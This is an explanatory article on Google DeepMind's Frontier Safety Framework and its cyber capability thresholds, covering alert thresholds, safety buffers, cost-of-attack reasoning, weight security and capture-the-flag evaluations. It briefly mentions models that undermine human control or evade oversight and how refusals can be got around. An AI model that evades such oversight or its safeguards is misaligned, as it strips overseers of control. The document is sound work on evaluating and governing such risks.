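# Google DeepMind's cyber capability thresholds and the Gemini models that reached the alert level

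## How the framework's thresholds and warnings work

The Frontier Safety Framework is a set of rules that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, wrote for the company's most capable models. It covers severe harm from help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and models that can speed up AI research or undermine human control. For these risks, the framework defines levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm without added safeguards. It also describes how Google tests for those levels and responds when a model comes near one.

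*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists 12 companies with such policies. Google DeepMind was the third frontier developer to adopt one, according to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Lewis Ho, Rohin Shah and six colleagues developed version 1.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, under leaders who included Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive. Version 2.0 credits five main authors. Four were among the main developers of version 1.0, and the fifth, Joslyn Barnhart, had contributed to it. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 credit nobody by name.

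When the framework launched, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described risks "beyond those posed by present-day models" in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind aimed to have the framework in operation by early 2025, well before it expected those risks to arise. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold that year.

Google DeepMind lists four versions on its website:

| Version | Published | What it contains on cyber |
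|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Two critical levels: one for attacks that a model carries out alone, one for help to a human attacker |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Two levels again, now defined by how far a model cuts the cost of an attack; first use of the term "alert threshold" |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | One level, for help with high-impact attacks |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | The same level, with stronger protection of the model against theft |

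Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (Rijo, 2026).

### Critical levels and the alerts below them

A critical capability level (CCL) is a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Google DeepMind sets each CCL by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determining the minimum abilities a model would need for one of them.

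A model that refuses every malicious request can still be at a critical level, because the level describes what the model is able to do, and its refusals are a safeguard that an attacker may get around. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind called its levels conservative and said it was unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm.

Google runs early warning evaluations to find out how close a model is to a critical level. These evaluations test for dangerous abilities and are based on specific routes to harm that staff have traced. Because Google runs them at intervals, a model could pass a critical level between rounds. Google therefore sets an alert threshold somewhat below the critical level, so that a model should cross it first. The distance between the two is the safety buffer.

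Only version 1.0 specifies the size of the buffer. It uses "effective compute", a single measure combining model size, amount of training data, algorithm quality and raw computation. Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It aimed to design the tests so that a model would set off the warning before it came within that same distance of the critical level.

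The warning buffer is as wide as the testing interval so that tests catch models before they reach the critical level. Suppose a model would reach that level at an effective compute of C. The warning then has to go off for any model at C/6 or above. A model just below C/6 at its last test would set off no warning, but its next test is due after a sixfold increase in effective compute, when it would be just below C and would set off the warning. This should work for every model if dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute and the tests bring out what the model can really do, though neither condition is certain to hold.

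Later versions keep the buffer but no longer give numbers for it. In version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), alert thresholds are set "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, and Google may test more often or move the thresholds if progress outpaces the buffer. None of the four versions gives a test score that triggers the cyber alert, so readers can't tell from the framework alone how wide the cyber buffer is.

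When Google reports that a model has reached the alert threshold, it means that this model or a successor may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, not that the model has already reached it. Google must then examine its models more closely and prepare for one to reach the critical level. If one does, Google must show before release that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

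Version 3.1 also introduced the tracked capability level (TCL), a threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. It differs from an alert threshold, which signals that a model is approaching the capability for severe harm. Google has set tracked levels for weapons of mass destruction and for models able to evade oversight, but none for cyber.

### The cyber terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its setup, that lets an outsider do things the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is code or a sequence of inputs that takes advantage of the flaw. Finding a vulnerability and writing a working exploit for it are separate skills, so a model may be good at the first and poor at the second.

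An attack on a well-run organisation needs more than one exploit. The attacker has to study the target, find a way in, gain a foothold, move to more valuable machines without setting off alarms, and finally steal data or shut something down. Security specialists call this sequence the kill chain. In version 1.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind reasoned that severe attacks on important targets take expertise and effort along the whole chain, and that a capable model could help amateurs through the difficult steps. Evaluators often score the stages separately for the same reason. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, and in one test the security company Wiz had the model probe live web systems without access to their source code. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) lists separate results for mapping the points open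 to attack, finding vulnerabilities and producing evidence that they were real.

Many tests of AI models' cyber capabilities are capture-the-flag challenges, a format that began as a competition for human hackers. The organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable system, and whoever recovers it has solved the challenge. Marking is simple because it only requires checking the string. However, a typical challenge contains a flaw that somebody put there to be found, and no security team is watching the system while the model tries things out. Success therefore shows that the model has a skill attackers need, but not whether it could complete a real attack.

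Google DeepMind's cyber levels are also based on a distinction between autonomy and uplift. A model has autonomy when it can carry out an attack from start to finish without human guidance. It gives uplift when it makes a human attacker more effective, for instance by writing an exploit in an hour that would have taken the attacker a month. A model can have one of these capabilities without much of the other. For example, a model that writes excellent exploits but loses track of long operations would greatly help a skilled criminal but accomplish little on its own. Another model might run a crude attack unaided against a thousand badly defended small firms but be of no help to an expert.

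Uplift is the harder of the two to measure because an evaluator has to estimate what the attacker would have managed without the model, and that estimate depends on which other tools the attacker is assumed to have. In version 3.1, the baseline is an attacker with no generative AI.

### One model, from test to release

Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google must carry out a full critical capability assessment before it first releases a new model outside the company. It may skip this for a small release to trusted testers if its internal reviewers find that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical level. Google gives later updates of the model a lighter check first, and a full assessment only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable.

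The cyber part of the assessment consists mainly of early warning evaluations. Testers give the model plenty of computation and scaffolding, which is software that lets it run commands, use tools and work through many steps, because people who later build on the model will do the same. Without enough of either, the model would score too low, and testers could miss an alert that should have been triggered.

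If a model performs well enough to reach the cyber alert threshold, Google must assess how close it is to the critical level and analyse the risk, with internal and external experts "as needed". The assessment may not give a definite answer. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi remarks that Google's summary for that model "cannot rule out various thresholds".

Google uses this closer assessment to draw up a response plan for the alert. Most plans centre on safeguards. If the model turns out to be far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable, the plan may do little more than reset the alert threshold so that it gives useful warning about the next model. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind made senior internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, responsible for approving response plans. The governance section of version 3.1 names no such body, and frontierrisk calls that section "thin".

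If Google concludes that the model has not reached the critical level, version 3.1 treats the cyber risk as acceptable for further development and for release, and Google does not have to write a safety case. Google releases the model with its usual safeguards, plus any that the response plan adds. The plan is mainly a way to prepare for later models.

Google has to do much more if the model has reached the critical level. It has to develop safeguards aimed at the dangerous ability, which could include training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, verifying users' identities and closing accounts. Google then tests whether attackers could get past these safeguards. It also has to write a safety case, a reviewable argument that the severe risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. The model can still go on general release, but only after the appropriate internal body has accepted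 that argument.

The safety case may draw on the strength of the safeguards, the scale of the release, the record of past misuse and what other companies have already released. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can argue that its own release adds little risk. This argument has some merit, because withholding one model protects few people when attackers can use another. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

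For each critical level, the framework also recommends a security level for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who steals them can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. Google uses a scale from RAND, an American research institute, whose security levels (SL) rise with the strength of the attackers that a developer should be able to keep out. For the cyber levels, versions 2.0 and 3.0 recommend level 2. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists access management, secure storage and the detection of suspicious activity as examples of measures at that level. Version 3.1 raises the recommendation to "2+", a level Google added to the scale to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups as well. Google may accept weaker protection than recommended if it judges the existing protection adequate, for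 example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

Google makes nearly all of these judgments itself, and in version 3.1 it acknowledges that they will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Outside testers take part in some assessments. The cyber chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has a section on independent external testing. Google aims to share information with governments when a model at a critical level poses a material risk to public safety that safeguards have not dealt with. Version 3.1 contains no such commitment for an alert, although in 2024 Google DeepMind was exploring whether to notify "relevant stakeholder bodies" at that earlier point.

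## The two cyber levels of May 2024

Version 1.0 of the framework contains seven critical capability levels in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research. Two of the seven concern cyberattacks. Both are labeled "level 1", and Google expected to add higher cyber levels later. Google DeepMind called the document exploratory and expected the levels to change as it learned more.

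### What the levels covered

Cyber autonomy level 1 applies to a model "capable of fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture". Opportunistic attackers search the internet for anyone with a known weakness instead of choosing a victim in advance, and often find small organisations that haven't updated their software. Google reasoned that people with limited expertise can already carry out harmful attacks of this kind, but automation would make them much cheaper and possible at scale. A criminal who can handle a few victims a week by hand might, with automation, attack thousands at once, limited mainly by the price of computing.

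Cyber enablement level 1 applies to a model "capable of enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks". Google's example was an attack that disrupts critical national infrastructure. A human runs the attack, and the model supplies the missing expertise. Google saw this risk growing as models got better at generating text, programming and using tools, since each skill helps with different steps of an attack. For example, an amateur might use a model to write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password, and then to write code that exploits a flaw inside the company's network.

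Both definitions leave gaps. A model might do nearly all the work of an opportunistic attack but need a person to spend a few minutes choosing between victims. This would cut the cost of an attack almost as much as full automation would, but read literally, the autonomy level doesn't cover it. Another model might let professional hackers break into a power company in a week instead of three months. The enablement level wouldn't apply because the hackers aren't amateurs, even though the danger to the power supply would clearly have grown. Google DeepMind (2025) later reworded both levels around the cost of an attack, so they can cover cases like these.

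Google also left "amateur", "sophisticated" and "severe" undefined. An amateur could be a teenager who has never programmed or a systems administrator who has never attacked anything. A model might make the administrator dangerous long before it could do the same for the teenager, so two teams of testers could disagree about whether the same model had reached the level. The infrastructure example only partly clarifies "severe", because it could cover anything from an hour's power cut in one town to a week's blackout across a country.

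Google did use a number elsewhere in version 1.0, where the first level for machine learning research gives the example of a model that makes algorithmic progress three times as fast. OpenAI's definition of "medium" cyber risk, quoted in the August 2024 edition of METR's comparison, also includes a number. Its example is a model that more than halves the time operators need for key tasks. Such a figure depends on which tasks the testers choose, but outsiders can at least check the measurement and argue about it.

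Some readers thought the levels were too high. In *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that six of the framework's seven levels felt like capabilities that would be "a Really Big Deal". He added that nobody could judge whether a threshold was too high without knowing its safeguards, which version 1.0 did not specify.

### The "pass" condition and the testing schedule

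In version 1.0, Google called the trigger for an alert a "pass" condition. A model that passed had shown enough dangerous ability to set off the early warning.

Google hadn't published a pass condition for either cyber level or named the tests it would use. Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, wrote in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* (2024) that the document was light on technical detail about how Google would run its evaluations. Dragan and colleagues pointed to earlier work by the laboratory's safety team on estimating how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. Such estimates matter for an early warning because two models can both score zero on a hard task even when one is a single step from solving it.

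The schedule was much more exact, with a test due after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. METR quotes a definition of effective compute from Anthropic, a rival developer, as roughly the amount of computation it would have taken to train the model without any improvements in training techniques. If a company trains a new model with three times the computation of its last one, using a method that gets twice as much out of each unit, the new model has six times the effective compute and a test is due.

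To estimate this, a developer can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. They then use scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's size, data, computation and performance, to work out how much computation the old method would have needed to do equally well. Google estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the common rule of thumb that training computation grows with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. If both grow by the same factor, that factor is the square root of six, or about 2.4.

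Effective compute measures general ability, though, so a model can get much better at hacking while its effective compute hardly changes. A short period of fine-tuning on security problems or a better set of tools might be enough. Google counted such gains as part of a model's capabilities, including any from "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding. The three-month rule gave Google a chance to detect them. Stein-Perlman complained that version 1.0 didn't mention testing models after release, when users may find better ways to prompt them or connect them to tools. A senior DeepMind employee replied that the rule was meant to cover released models too, and blamed poor wording.

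Google's compute interval between tests was the widest of the three that METR compared. Anthropic's policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI's after every twofold increase. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google twice. A wider interval makes the developer rely more heavily on its safety buffer, though it can still be safe if the warning comes early enough.

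### How much warning the buffer gives

Google set the standard for the buffer in a footnote. The company had to be confident that a model would pass the tests before coming within one testing interval of a critical level.

Suppose a model would reach cyber enablement level 1 at an effective compute of 600, in arbitrary units. To meet the standard, the tests have to be easy enough for any model at 100 or above to pass. Suppose also that models begin to pass at exactly 100, and that Google tests at 16, 96 and 576. Only the model at 576 passes. The warning comes in time, but the critical level is only about 4 per cent more effective compute away. If Google had tested at 17 and then 102, the warning would have come at 102, when reaching the critical level would still take almost six times as much effective compute.

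The same tests, run at the same interval, could leave Google with plenty of time to prepare or almost none, depending on when the rounds fell. This is also true under the three-month rule. If a model would reach the level in month 12 and Google tests in months 2, 5, 8 and 11, the first pass might come in month 11, leaving one month to prepare.

Google could guarantee more time by making the tests easier. If models started to pass at an effective compute of 50 rather than 100, the first pass would come before 300, leaving at least a doubling before the critical level. The footnote allows this, since it only requires a model to pass before it comes within sixfold of the level. However, Google didn't give a figure for any extra margin or estimate how long it would need to prepare its safeguards.

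The standard also allows models to pass when they are far from the critical level, since it requires only that every model near the level has passed. If models began to pass the tests at 20 rather than 100, the tests would still meet the standard, but the first warning could come when the level was still thirty times further on. The buffer also doesn't imply that anyone will train a model large enough to reach the level. So neither Google nor anyone reading about it later could conclude from a pass on the cyber tests that a model would soon reach the critical level.

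### If the safeguards weren't ready

Google recognised that a model might reach the alert level before suitable safeguards were in place. If that happened, it "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". This was meant to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security, and that Google didn't deploy a model at that level without appropriate safeguards against misuse.

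Security has to come first because thieves can steal a model's weights before the company releases it. Safeguards against misuse can wait until release. Google used "deployment" to mean release outside the company, as a senior DeepMind employee confirmed in reply to Stein-Perlman, so the promise about deployment did not cover staff using a dangerous model internally.

If a model passed the early warning evaluations, Google didn't have to stop work on it. It could choose "additional protocols" instead, such as a more precise set of early warning evaluations. If these showed that the model was still well short of the critical level, Google could keep training it. This is reasonable because the original tests may raise an alert far too early. But a company that wants to release a model has an obvious incentive to prefer a second test to a pause, and version 1.0 sets no standard for how convincing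 that test must be.

Google also published two scales of safeguards, one for security and one for deployment. The security scale has five levels:

| Google's level | Main protection for the weights | Approximate RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal industry controls, such as multi-factor authentication | None given |
| 1 | Limited access to the most valuable models, with development models kept apart from those in use | 3 |
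| 2 | No access for one person acting alone outside the core research team, unless there is a business need | 3 to 4 |
| 3 | Hardened, closely logged workstations for anyone who can still reach the weights alone | 4 |
| 4 | Generally no human access at all, with specialised hardware to protect the weights | 5 |

Google gives similar protection a lower level number than RAND does. By these equivalences, the RAND level 2 that Google later recommended for its cyber levels is weaker than Google's level 1 in this table.

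Google labelled level 0 the "status quo", which surprised Stein-Perlman, who had assumed the company was already around level 2 or 3. The DeepMind employee answered that Google already took some of the measures that RAND listed at its own level 3, including advanced red-teaming, in which staff attack the company's systems to find weaknesses, and a programme against insider threats. The table therefore doesn't fully describe Google's security at the time.

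The deployment scale starts with general safety training and filters at level 0. At level 1, Google adds the industry's usual safeguards against misuse of the dangerous capability and tests them periodically. At level 2, it uses a safety case to set a target for how well the safeguards must hold up, and releases the model only after a red team has shown that the safeguards meet it. The aim is to keep incidents below a number fixed in advance. Level 3 would prevent anyone from reaching the capability, but Google said that how to do this technically was an open research problem.

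Google described the deployment measures as illustrative, partly because harmful and beneficial uses of a capability can be hard to tell apart. This is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where a defender checking whether a flaw is serious may ask a model for the same exploit an attacker would. A filter that blocks one of them will usually block the other.

Neither scale was tied to the critical levels, so a model at cyber enablement level 1 didn't automatically call for level 1 security or level 1 deployment safeguards. Google planned to work out how to pair the levels later. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan called this a key area of work while they piloted the framework.

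This gap weakened the commitment to pause. Google promised to act if a model passed a threshold before safeguards "at appropriate levels" were ready, but nobody outside the company could know what level was appropriate for a model that might help an amateur attack a power grid. The text allowed Google to choose level 1 security, which might give it no reason to pause, or level 4, which might force it to stop for a long time.

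Stein-Perlman's broader objection was that the framework contained no commitments. Google often wrote that it would "aim" to do something and never used the word "commit". Shah and colleagues accepted that this was accurate, and explained that the science was at an early stage and best practices would have to change. They argued that what mattered was whether the work got done, and that Google had already tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities and published the results. This is evidence that Google was willing to run the tests, but weaker evidence that it would delay a valuable product, because the team had concluded that Gemini 1.5 posed no extreme risk.

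Google made a firmer promise the following week at a summit in Seoul, where it and fifteen other companies signed voluntary commitments. These commitments, which METR quotes, included not developing or deploying a model at all if safeguards couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds the company had set. Google still had to decide what those thresholds and safeguards would be.

By its own account, Google met its early-2025 target for implementing version 1.0. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025), Google DeepMind reported that it had built the framework into its process for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. The same announcement introduced version 2.0.

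## The February 2025 revision: cyber risk defined by the cost of an attack

In version 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind kept two cyber levels but defined both by how much a model lowers the cost of an attack. These definitions were in force when the company tested Gemini 2.5. In its announcement, the company highlighted the new version's security recommendations, a more consistent process for applying safeguards, and a first approach to handling models that deliberately undermine human control. It didn't mention the new cyber definitions, although they changed which models would count as dangerous.

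### The two definitions

A model reaches cyber autonomy level 1 if attackers can use it to "drastically reduce the cost" of complete attacks on organisations with weak security. The level covers attacks that delete or steal critical information or disable key systems. Google DeepMind gives full automation as one example of how a model could reduce the cost, whereas in version 1.0 full automation was the only criterion. Because the threshold concerns the cost of the entire attack, a model that only speeds up the search for victims wouldn't qualify unless that search was most of the work.

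Cyber uplift level 1 replaces the old enablement level. A model reaches it if it gives significant help with high-impact attacks and so cuts their overall cost, in money or other resources, by "an order of magnitude or more" (to a tenth or less). Google's examples of high impact are stealing sensitive information from a well-defended organisation, disrupting its key systems, and causing predictable, large-scale effects on critical national infrastructure. An attack that cut power to one small town for an hour would probably not count as high-impact.

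The new wording covers both cases that version 1.0 left out. A model that needs a person to choose between victims can now reach the autonomy level, because it removes nearly all of the cost of an attack. A model that lets the professional hackers get into a power company in a week instead of three months cuts their working time about thirteenfold, which would meet the uplift definition if their costs fall in proportion.

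However, only the uplift level has a number. In the autonomy level, "drastically" could mean five times cheaper or a hundred times cheaper, so two teams could agree on a model's test results but disagree about whether it had reached that level.

For the uplift level, Google measures the saving against what an attack would have cost with the AI tools of 2024. Because this baseline is fixed, small improvements are added together. If each new model halved the cost of an attack, no single model would cut it tenfold, but the fourth would reduce it to a sixteenth of the 2024 level.

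The drawback is that this baseline leaves out any help attackers were already getting from AI by then. If the tools of 2024 had halved the cost of an attack, a model would have to cut it to a twentieth of the cost without AI. Google used a stricter baseline for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, comparing the model's help with having no generative AI at all.

### From amateurs to well-resourced attackers

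In version 1.0, Google DeepMind worried about an amateur carrying out an attack that only experts could manage before. The uplift definition in version 2.0 doesn't specify a type of attacker, but the reasoning beside it describes "fairly well-resourced threat actors" attacking critical businesses, national government bodies and infrastructure. These attackers can already do serious damage, and Google DeepMind worries that they could do it for less money, and therefore more often.

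A criminal group with $5 million to spend could pay for five attacks at $1 million each, or fifty at $100,000. It probably wouldn't carry out all fifty, since it would also need enough suitable targets and enough people to handle the stolen data or collect ransoms. But even a few more attacks each year would matter if the targets were hospitals or power companies.

The change also affects what testers have to measure. To find out whether a model makes amateurs dangerous, they could give beginners a difficult task and count how many complete it with the model's help. To find out how much time and money the model saves professionals who would have succeeded anyway, they first need a good estimate of what expert attackers normally spend.

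A model can pose one kind of danger without the other. One that explains the basics well might greatly improve a beginner's chances of carrying out an attack but barely lower a professional's costs. Another might write excellent exploits but need an expert to direct it. The version 1.0 threshold fits the first model better, and the version 2.0 threshold fits the second better.

The new definition could still cover help given to an amateur, though it isn't clear how Google would calculate the reduction in cost. If someone who can't write an exploit would otherwise have paid a specialist, a model that writes one for a few dollars makes the attack far cheaper. But if no specialist would have taken the job, there is no earlier price to compare with.

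### What a tenfold cut requires

A month after version 2.0 appeared, Google DeepMind researchers set out the economic argument in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). They argued that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is a steep fall in the cost of attack stages that used to be slow or expensive, or required a lot of skill. Five of the paper's eight authors are also credited in version 2.0.

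When one stage of an attack becomes cheaper, the effect on the total cost depends on that stage's share of it. Suppose an attack on a well-defended company costs $1 million: $100,000 to study the target, $400,000 to find a vulnerability and write an exploit, $100,000 to gain a foothold, $250,000 to move through the network unnoticed, and $150,000 to steal the data. If a model did all the exploit work for free, the total would fall by 40 per cent to $600,000, a reduction by a factor of only about 1.7.

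| Stages the model makes free (invented figures) | Cost that remains | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit work | $600,000 | 1.7 |
| Exploit work and movement through the network | $350,000 | 2.9 |
| Exploit work, movement and data theft | $200,000 | 5 |
| Everything except gaining a foothold | $100,000 | 10 |

If a model removes a fraction *f* of the total cost of an attack, the cost falls by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). A tenfold reduction therefore requires removing 90 per cent of the cost. The model could achieve this by making every stage ten times cheaper, or by making most stages free and leaving one small stage unchanged. The remaining 10 per cent also has to cover the cost of running the model.

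A model can therefore be extraordinarily good at one stage and remain well below the uplift level. In the invented attack, a model that made exploit work a hundred times cheaper would bring the total down to $604,000, about the same as if that work were free. If the same model gave no help with moving through the network, the attack could become at most four times cheaper, even if every other stage were free. Any stage that accounts for more than a tenth of the total cost can keep a model below the uplift level in this way.

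Testers therefore need to focus most on the expensive stages, which Rodriguez and colleagues call bottlenecks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, similarly advises companies to identify the points in an attack where AI help would matter most. The most expensive stage also changes as models improve. In the example, once a model has cut the cost of exploits to almost nothing, movement through the network accounts for over 40 per cent of the remaining cost.

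In some attacks, much more of the money goes to a single step. If an attacker spent 92 per cent of the budget on finding one unknown flaw, a model that did only that job would make the attack more than twelve times cheaper. The same model might do very little to reduce the cost of an attack that relied on tricking employees. Google didn't specify whether the cost has to fall tenfold for just one kind of high-impact attack or for several, which could determine whether a model with one outstanding skill reaches the level.

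The answer also depends on what the attacker already has. In the report that sets out its security levels, RAND (2024) notes that states and other persistent attackers build reusable tools, so their next attack costs much less than the first. In the invented example, a group that already had a working exploit would pay $600,000 for its next attack, and a model that wrote exploits for free would not reduce that cost. The same model would save a new group $400,000. Version 2.0 is concerned with fairly well-resourced attackers, so testers could get quite different results depending on which group they had in mind.

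### Protecting the weights

Google DeepMind also recommended a security level for each critical capability level, which it had not done in version 1.0. On RAND's scale, it recommended level 2 for both cyber levels, level 3 for models that could substantially speed up AI development, and level 4 for those that could fully automate it.

A developer at level 2 can probably stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, as well as low-priority attacks by capable groups. RAND's list of measures includes keeping weights on servers rather than on employees' own devices, requiring hardware security keys for sensitive access, and bringing in outside reviewers. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system with only level 2 protection, but protection against them and against organised cybercrime begins at level 3. Google adopted RAND's aims for each level but not its list of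 measures, so outsiders can't use the list to check whether Google has reached level 2.

Google acknowledged that thieves could use stolen weights to attack poorly defended organisations at scale. However, it thought that cybersecurity might improve as models reached the critical levels, which would reduce the harm. It called the net harm from a theft "relatively ambiguous" and treated this as a reason against stricter security, which would slow innovation more. At level 3, for example, RAND recommends that fewer people have access to the weights, and that those who do work through software that makes copying harder.

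The argument about better defence has some merit. If defenders use a capable model to find and repair flaws before anyone steals it, the thief's copy will find fewer flaws to exploit. But defenders can get this benefit from a normal release, without any theft. The theft gives an attacker a copy that Google can't monitor or switch off. Better defences may reduce the harm, but they don't make the effect of the theft ambiguous.

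Defences are also likely to improve most slowly at the organisations covered by the autonomy level. A small firm that already leaves known flaws unrepaired won't become much safer just because a model can find more of them, since somebody still has to install the repairs. In the meantime, an attacker with stolen weights could scan thousands of such firms.

Level 2 security is also a problem for the uplift level because well-resourced attackers might try to steal the model. Google recommended the same security for its biological and chemical threshold, partly because the low-resourced attackers it had in mind were unlikely to be able to steal the weights. It didn't make that argument for the uplift level, where it wouldn't apply to well-resourced cyberattackers. RAND designed level 3 to keep out attackers such as major criminal hacking groups, which would have both a reason to want the model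 and some ability to steal it.

A better argument for level 2 is that one company can't solve the problem alone. If several developers have equally capable models, thieves can target the one with the weakest security. Google DeepMind called this a collective-action problem and presented its levels as minimums for the whole field. It said some of its own practices might exceed them, but also warned in version 2.0 that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

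Level 2 may have been a low minimum for the industry, though. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart gave a personal estimate that most leading laboratories were just finishing level 2 and working towards level 3. Thiergart noted that the laboratories don't publish the information needed to confirm this.

### From an alert to a response plan

Version 2.0 replaced the term "pass" condition with "alert threshold", which makes it clear that reaching it is a warning. Google also dropped version 1.0's fixed testing schedule, which had only been an aim. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind intends to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might be an exceptional advance on earlier ones.

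A flexible schedule makes sense for cyber, since effective compute is a poor guide to hacking ability. But it makes alerts harder to interpret, because their meaning depends on when the next round of tests is due. A model might have to be very close to the level to trigger an alert if that round is two months away, while a much weaker model should trigger one if it is a year away. Readers who don't know the interval can't tell from an alert how close the model is to the level, or notice when a test is overdue.

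In version 1.0, Google didn't name anyone to approve the response plan that follows an alert. In version 2.0, it assigns this to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and lists three examples: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how the company is carrying out the framework.

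Naming the councils makes it clearer who is responsible, but all three are part of the company. Google joined their names with "and/or", so approval from one could be enough. It set no deadline or standard for the plan and didn't promise to publish it. Google aims to inform governments when a model reaches a critical level, but not when it only triggers an alert. The information may include test results and Google's plans for reducing the risk.

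The response plan depends on the closer assessment. If the model is still "quite distant" from the critical level, Google may respond just by adding assessments that would show when stronger safeguards are needed. This is a sensible response to a false alarm, and version 1.0 allowed something similar. But Google didn't define "quite distant", so the same alert could lead to new safeguards or only to more testing, depending on a judgment that outsiders don't see.

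At the other extreme, Google's available safeguards may be inadequate. The response plan then "may involve" pausing release or further development until Google has adequate ones. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would" pause or take additional steps. That promise was firmer even if Google chose the additional steps, because they had to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security. Google omitted this requirement from the equivalent passage in version 2.0, so a plan could let training continue without showing how Google would prevent a model from reaching a critical level before appropriate security was in place.

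The strictest rule in version 2.0 is that a governance body must accept the safety case before a model becomes generally available, but it applies only if the model has reached a critical level. Google adapted this process from level 2 of the old deployment scale and extended it to every critical level for misuse. Google defined general availability as public release for production use without significant restrictions, so the rule doesn't cover a trial version or a release limited to selected customers.

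Version 2.0 contains no such condition on release for a model that has set off the alert but not reached the critical level. Whether Google pauses depends on the response plan and on the council that approves it. Seven months later, in version 3.0, Google DeepMind removed the sentence about a hold from its rules on response plans.

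## How Google DeepMind tests a model's cyber capability

Google DeepMind used two collections of capture-the-flag challenges to test the Gemini 2.5 models against the two cyber levels in version 2.0. The older collection, the autonomous offence suite, helps show whether a model could carry out attacks alone. Google built the newer one, the key skills benchmark, to estimate how much a model could help a human attacker. The results are counts of solved challenges, so Google's experts have to judge from them how the model would affect the cost of real attacks.

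### The autonomous offence suite

Google was already testing the first generation of Gemini models for hacking skills. The technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes how Google gave them a command line and a range of capture-the-flag challenges. The stronger models solved various entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled with tasks that needed longer exploration and planning. They were also poor at recognising security flaws in source code.

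Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the suite in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), and Google went on to use it for Gemini 2.5. It combines challenges from three places:

| Set | Challenges | Grade | Matching human skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 76 | Easy | College student |
| Google's in-house set | 13 | Medium | Graduate student |
| Hack The Box | 13 | Hard | Experienced security professional |

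The InterCode-CTF challenges come from picoCTF, a hacking competition for students. The original set has 100 challenges, and Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, part of a public library of AI tests, keeps 78 of them. The same library includes all 13 in-house challenges, which cover topics such as website flaws, databases and password cracking, according to Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*. Anyone can download both sets, so a model's training data may include the solutions.

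Google gives one grade to each set, so an unusually tricky picoCTF problem still counts as easy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead grades its cyber tasks by years of experience. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, apprentice-level tasks need less than a year, while expert-level tasks typically need ten or more. This measure is more precise than "graduate student", which could describe someone with any amount of experience in hacking competitions, including none.

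In each challenge, the model has to break into a simulated server and find the flag. Google lets it try several times and counts the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. A model that solves a challenge may therefore do so only rarely.

In the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google argues that a model that scores poorly on this suite can't fully automate an attack. This is reasonable, since a model that can't solve small, self-contained exercises is unlikely to break into a real company by itself. But a model can reach version 2.0's autonomy level without full automation. A model that fails most of the Hack The Box challenges might still remove most of the cost of attacking a badly defended firm if a person helped with the difficult steps. A low score is therefore weaker evidence against the autonomy level than against full automation.

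Google doesn't use the suite to judge the uplift level, because a model could speed up human attackers at stages of an attack that these challenges don't cover.

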